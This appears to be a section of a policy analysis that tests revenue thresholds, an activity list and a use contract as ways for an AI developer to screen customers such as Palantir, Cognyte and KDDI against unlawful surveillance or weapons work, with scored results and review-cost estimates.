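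Alphabet, Google's parent, is the cloud company in the test. It is not in SIPRI's ranking of arms companies for 2024, in which the lowest-ranked company had arms revenue of $1.07bn, or about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's revenue that year. SIPRI ranks only companies for which it has enough data, so Alphabet could have more military revenue than that and still be missing. But it would need $17.5bn of military revenue to reach 5 per cent, which would make it the tenth-largest arms company in the world.

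The last two companies, Cognyte and KDDI, appeared in the Norwegian cases. Cognyte, a surveillance vendor, had revenue of $400m in the year to January 2026, according to edgar.tools. KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, supported MPT, Myanmar's state phone operator. KDDI says it has since reduced that support, so the test uses the partnership as it stood when the Council on Ethics assessed it in 2023.

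| Company | Arms or surveillance revenue | Share of its revenue | Source | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $64.7bn (2024) | 91 per cent | Scarazzato and colleagues | Sales of surveillance equipment as a separate figure |
| Rheinmetall | $8.2bn (2024) | 78 per cent | Scarazzato and colleagues | The same |
| Honeywell | $6.1bn (2024) | 16 per cent | Scarazzato and colleagues | The same |
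| Thyssenkrupp | $2.3bn (2024) | 6.0 per cent | Scarazzato and colleagues | The same |
| Palantir | $1.37bn, military only (2025) | About 31 per cent | Al-Monitor and edgar.tools | Sales to police and border agencies |
| Alphabet | Unknown | Assumed below 5 per cent | Assumption | Military and police revenue |
| Cognyte | Most of $400m (year to January 2026) | Assumed above 90 per cent | edgar.tools and the Council on Ethics | Which clients need a judge's warrant |
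| KDDI | Unknown | Assumed below 5 per cent | Assumption | Revenue from Myanmar |

None of these companies reports revenue from unlawful surveillance. The test therefore counts arms and surveillance revenue together, as a developer relying on available figures probably would. Most of the mistakes below occur because this total doesn't measure unlawful surveillance.

### The requests and the rules

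Each company asks the developer for something slightly different, but only Palantir's request closely follows its real business. Palantir's annual report, *Form 10-K*, describes a platform called AIP that connects customers' data to language models from outside suppliers, so Palantir could well ask to offer a developer's model there.

| Company | Fictional request | Right answer under the aim |
|---|---|---|
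| Lockheed Martin | Draft maintenance manuals for combat aircraft | Serve |
| Rheinmetall | Plan shifts at an ammunition plant | Serve |
| Honeywell | Sort fault reports from heating controls | Serve |
| Thyssenkrupp | Check quality records for steel | Serve |
| Palantir | Offer the model to all its customers through AIP | Depends on the end customer |
| Alphabet | Resell the model through Google's cloud | Depends on the end customer |
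| Cognyte | Summarise intercepted messages for its clients | Refuse, unless it can show that the interception is lawful |
| KDDI | Search call records on every network it supports, including MPT's | Refuse the work for MPT |

Serving an ammunition plant is the right answer here only because planning shifts there doesn't help anyone spy on people. Many readers will find that answer odd.

The developer tries five rules:

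- **5 per cent:** refuse any company with 5 per cent or more of its revenue from arms and surveillance.
- **30 per cent:** the same, with a higher threshold.
- **30 per cent or $5bn:** refuse a company that reaches either figure.
- **Activity list:** refuse any company that sells or operates tools for intercepting private messages or locating phones on behalf of police or security services, however little it earns from them.
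- **Use contract:** set no company-wide number. A reviewer checks each request, and the contract allows the stated use and forbids unlawful surveillance.

### Results

| Company | 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 30 per cent or $5bn | Activity list | Use contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Serve |
| Rheinmetall | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Serve |
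| Honeywell | Refuse | Serve | Refuse | Serve | Serve |
| Thyssenkrupp | Refuse | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve |
| Palantir | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Serve approved customers |
| Alphabet | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve approved customers |
| Cognyte | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| KDDI | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve, except for MPT |
| Wrongly refused | Lockheed Martin, Rheinmetall, Honeywell, Thyssenkrupp | Lockheed Martin, Rheinmetall | Lockheed Martin, Rheinmetall, Honeywell | None | None |
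| Wrongly served | KDDI | KDDI | KDDI | KDDI | None |

The last two rows leave out Palantir and Alphabet because a single yes or no is partly wrong for both. Refusing Palantir cuts off any hospitals and factories among its customers, while serving it without conditions makes the model available to every agency it sells to. When Palantir reported its fourth-quarter sales, its chief executive, Alex Karp, defended its surveillance technology, saying that it had safeguards against government overreach (LexisNexis, *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales*). A developer would need to know what those safeguards are and which agencies they cover, and it can't learn that from a share of revenue.

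The 5 per cent rule does worst, refusing a steel company over its quality records. At 30 per cent, the developer serves both diversified groups but still refuses two arms makers for a reason unrelated to its aim. With the dollar limit, it also mistakenly refuses Honeywell. An absolute threshold improved Norway's coal rule because the ministry objected to the tonnes of coal themselves. Counting arms revenue more thoroughly doesn't help this developer, because it doesn't object to that revenue.

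The choice of $5bn matters too. Under a 30 per cent rule, a developer would refuse 69 of the 100 companies in SIPRI's 2024 ranking, and the $5bn limit would add nine more, including Airbus and Safran. A $2bn limit would also add Thyssenkrupp, and a $1bn limit would cover all 100. A dollar limit has the practical advantage that developers can apply it without knowing a company's total revenue. The ranking lists $6.3bn in arms revenue for the Chinese engine maker AECC, for example, but no total revenue, so nobody can calculate the percentage of its revenue that comes from arms.

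KDDI passes all three numerical rules. It also passes the activity list, because it did not handle the surveillance software itself. Widening the list to cover any company that supports a network on which a government listens to calls would exclude much of the world's telecoms industry, because most governments can order phone companies to tap a line.

The activity list otherwise gives good results, but some of them depend on assumptions. Lockheed Martin passes only if it sells no interception tools to police or security services, and such a product could go unnoticed within its $71bn of revenue. Someone would have to search every large applicant's catalogue, while a percentage rule requires only one figure from each applicant's accounts.

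### Why the use contract looks so good

The use contract makes no mistakes here, largely because the test assumes that each company states its purpose honestly and that the reviewer has enough time to consider it. If Cognyte had asked for "document search", a reviewer might well have approved the request.

The developer could still discover the real use later if it ran the model on its own servers. It might not be able to do so with Palantir, which advertises in its annual report that customers can run its software "in virtually any environment". If the model ran inside a classified network, the developer would have to rely on the customer's word, as Anthropic did with its two limits on the US military.

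Alphabet raises a different problem, because Google's contracts with its customers may conflict with the developer's terms. Suppose the developer's contract requires Google to cut off any cloud customer that uses the model for unlawful surveillance. Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, reportedly bars Google from restricting Israel's use. If it does, and if it covers the developer's model, Google couldn't keep both promises. The developer should therefore ask about such clauses before it signs, and withhold the model from any customer that the reseller has no right to cut off.

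The contract is also the most expensive rule, because it took eight reviews to deal with eight companies.

### A new subsidiary and a wrong figure

Suppose Cognyte sets up a subsidiary with no revenue, no products and one employee to buy the model. Suppose also that SIPRI's estimate of Palantir's arms revenue is a fifth too high, and the true figure is about $1.1bn, or 24 per cent of total revenue.

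| Customer | 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 30 per cent or $5bn | Activity list | Use contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognyte | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cognyte through a new subsidiary | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve | Refuse |
| Palantir at 31 per cent | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Serve approved customers |
| Palantir at 24 per cent | Refuse | Serve | Serve | Serve | Serve approved customers |

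The subsidiary passes four rules if the developer looks only at the company that signs the contract, but fails all four if the developer counts the whole group. Cognyte was itself a new company when it split from Verint, so a developer that checked only Cognyte's own past sales then would have found little or nothing.

The use contract works better, because the subsidiary still wants help with intercepted messages. Applying the threshold to the whole group could still miss some applicants. Cognyte also sells through partner companies that install its products, and one with a small surveillance share of its own could apply for the model.

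For Palantir, an error of 2 per cent, far less than a fifth, would be enough to change the verdict, because its arms revenue is only about $27m above the 30 per cent line. It also seems to have crossed the line recently. Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* that its arms revenue grew by 67 per cent in 2025, which implies a share of about 28 per cent for 2024. A developer using a 30 per cent rule would have had to drop the company because its defence business had grown faster than the rest, however Palantir was using the model.

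Errors of this size are plausible because there is no agreed standard definition of arms revenue. For some companies, SIPRI uses their own figure for defence. For others, it takes the whole revenue of a defence division, which may include civilian sales, or makes an estimate from contract awards. Scarazzato and colleagues mark 11 of the 100 figures as highly uncertain, including the one for CASC, a Chinese aerospace company whose published arms revenue is exactly 30 per cent of its total. A rule of "30 per cent or more" would exclude CASC and a rule of "more than 30 per cent" would not, although the figure is not reliable to the nearest percentage point.

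If any one of SIPRI's arms figures could be a fifth too high or too low, 11 of the 95 companies with a published share could be on the wrong side of a 30 per cent threshold, including Rolls-Royce, at 32 per cent. Only three, including Thyssenkrupp, could be on the wrong side of a 5 per cent threshold, because so few of these companies have shares near it. The 30 per cent threshold might be more reliable for a developer whose customers were mostly civilian companies with small defence contracts.

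Shares can also change because the business itself has changed. Rheinmetall's rose from 78 per cent in 2024 to 100 per cent in 2025, after it sold its civilian businesses or converted them to arms production, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026). The arms share at Diehl, another German manufacturer, almost tripled in a decade and was 42 per cent in 2024, so Diehl probably crossed a 30 per cent threshold in that time. A developer that checked the share only when the account opened would have missed the change.

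### The same companies under another aim

Now suppose the developer aims to avoid helping anyone make or maintain weapons, so it counts only arms revenue. The requests stay the same. The developer should refuse Lockheed Martin's manuals and Rheinmetall's shift plans, and serve Honeywell, Thyssenkrupp and KDDI. Cognyte can't be scored, because its public figures don't show how much it earns from military intelligence agencies.

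| Rule | Mistakes when the aim is to avoid unlawful surveillance | Mistakes when the aim is to avoid weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Five | Two: Honeywell and Thyssenkrupp refused |
| 30 per cent | Three | None |
| 30 per cent or $5bn | Four | One: Honeywell refused |
| Activity list, with its surveillance wording | One | Two: Lockheed Martin and Rheinmetall served |
| Use contract, rewritten to forbid weapons work | None | None |

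The 30 per cent rule goes from three mistakes to none because arms revenue is now a fair guide to what the developer wants to avoid. The activity list does worse because it still covers surveillance, and a list of weapons would correct that. But the result for the 30 per cent rule depends on which companies are in the test. If Rolls-Royce replaced Thyssenkrupp and asked for help scheduling repairs to airliner engines, the developer would refuse harmless work, because 32 per cent of Rolls-Royce's revenue comes from arms.

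Palantir still can't be judged as a whole, but part of its business becomes easier to judge. The United States used the Maven Smart System, a defence department project involving Palantir, to identify targets in strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026)). A developer that wants to avoid contributing to weapons would refuse that project but could still serve a Palantir customer that runs a factory. Maven is harder to judge under the surveillance aim, because finding military targets abroad is not obviously unlawful surveillance.

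A developer could also object to serving arms companies at all, whatever they ask for. In that case, a company-wide percentage is the right kind of rule, but the developer would have to defend refusing to help an arms maker with its safety manuals.

### Using the number only to trigger a review

For the surveillance aim, the developer can avoid wrong refusals by never refusing a company on its percentage alone. A company above the threshold goes to a reviewer, who can ask the kind of questions the Council on Ethics asked. Other companies get service without a review.

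A 30 per cent trigger leads to reviews of four of the eight companies. A careful reviewer clears Lockheed Martin and Rheinmetall, sets conditions for Palantir and refuses Cognyte. A 5 per cent trigger adds reviews of Honeywell and Thyssenkrupp, and the reviewer clears both. Neither trigger leads to a review of KDDI or Alphabet.

A question on the application form works better. The developer could ask every applicant whether it wants the model for work on people's messages, faces or locations, or to resell it. Palantir, Alphabet, Cognyte and KDDI would all have to answer yes, so the developer would review exactly the four companies that need it. Adding the 30 per cent trigger would only produce two more reviews, both ending in approval.

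The percentage is still useful against applicants who lie. Cognyte could call its request "document search" and answer no to the question, but hiding that surveillance is most of its business would be much harder. KDDI could lie with less risk, because surveillance is too small a share of its revenue to expose the lie. For customers like KDDI, the developer would need another trigger, such as a contract with a state phone company in a country with a very low freedom score.

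How many reviews a trigger causes depends heavily on who applies. Among SIPRI's 100 companies, a 30 per cent trigger would cause 74 reviews and a 5 per cent trigger 99, if a missing figure also counts as a reason to look. Most of a developer's applicants would be nothing like these companies. Suppose that it has 50,000 applicants, as in the earlier comparison of rules and standards, and that:

- 2 per cent of them get at least 30 per cent of their revenue from arms and surveillance
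- 5 per cent of them get at least 5 per cent
- 20 per cent publish no usable figures
- 5 per cent answer yes to the question about messages, faces, locations and resale.

| What triggers a review | Reviews | Hours, at 20 per review |
|---|---|---|
| A share of 30 per cent or more | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| A share of 5 per cent or more | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| A share of 30 per cent or more, or no figures | 11,000 | 220,000 |
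| A share of 30 per cent or more, or a yes to the question | At most 3,500 | At most 70,000 |

Seventy thousand hours is a year's work for about 37 people, compared with more than 500 people for reviewing everyone. The developer would still be reviewing nearly ten times as many companies as the Council on Ethics worked on in 2025. Missing figures would create by far the most work if each one triggered a review, and most of those reviews would concern small private firms with nothing to hide. The developer could avoid most of this work by reviewing a company without figures only if it answered yes to the question or its account grew large.

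The reviews also go out of date. Cognyte expects its revenue to rise from $400m to about $448m in the next financial year, and Cognyte (2026) described one subscription deal that could more than triple. If a reviewer had approved a model for a small part of that deal, Cognyte's use of the model could triple without another review. The developer already meters use, so it could order a second review whenever an approved account's use doubled, without needing the customer's revenue figures.
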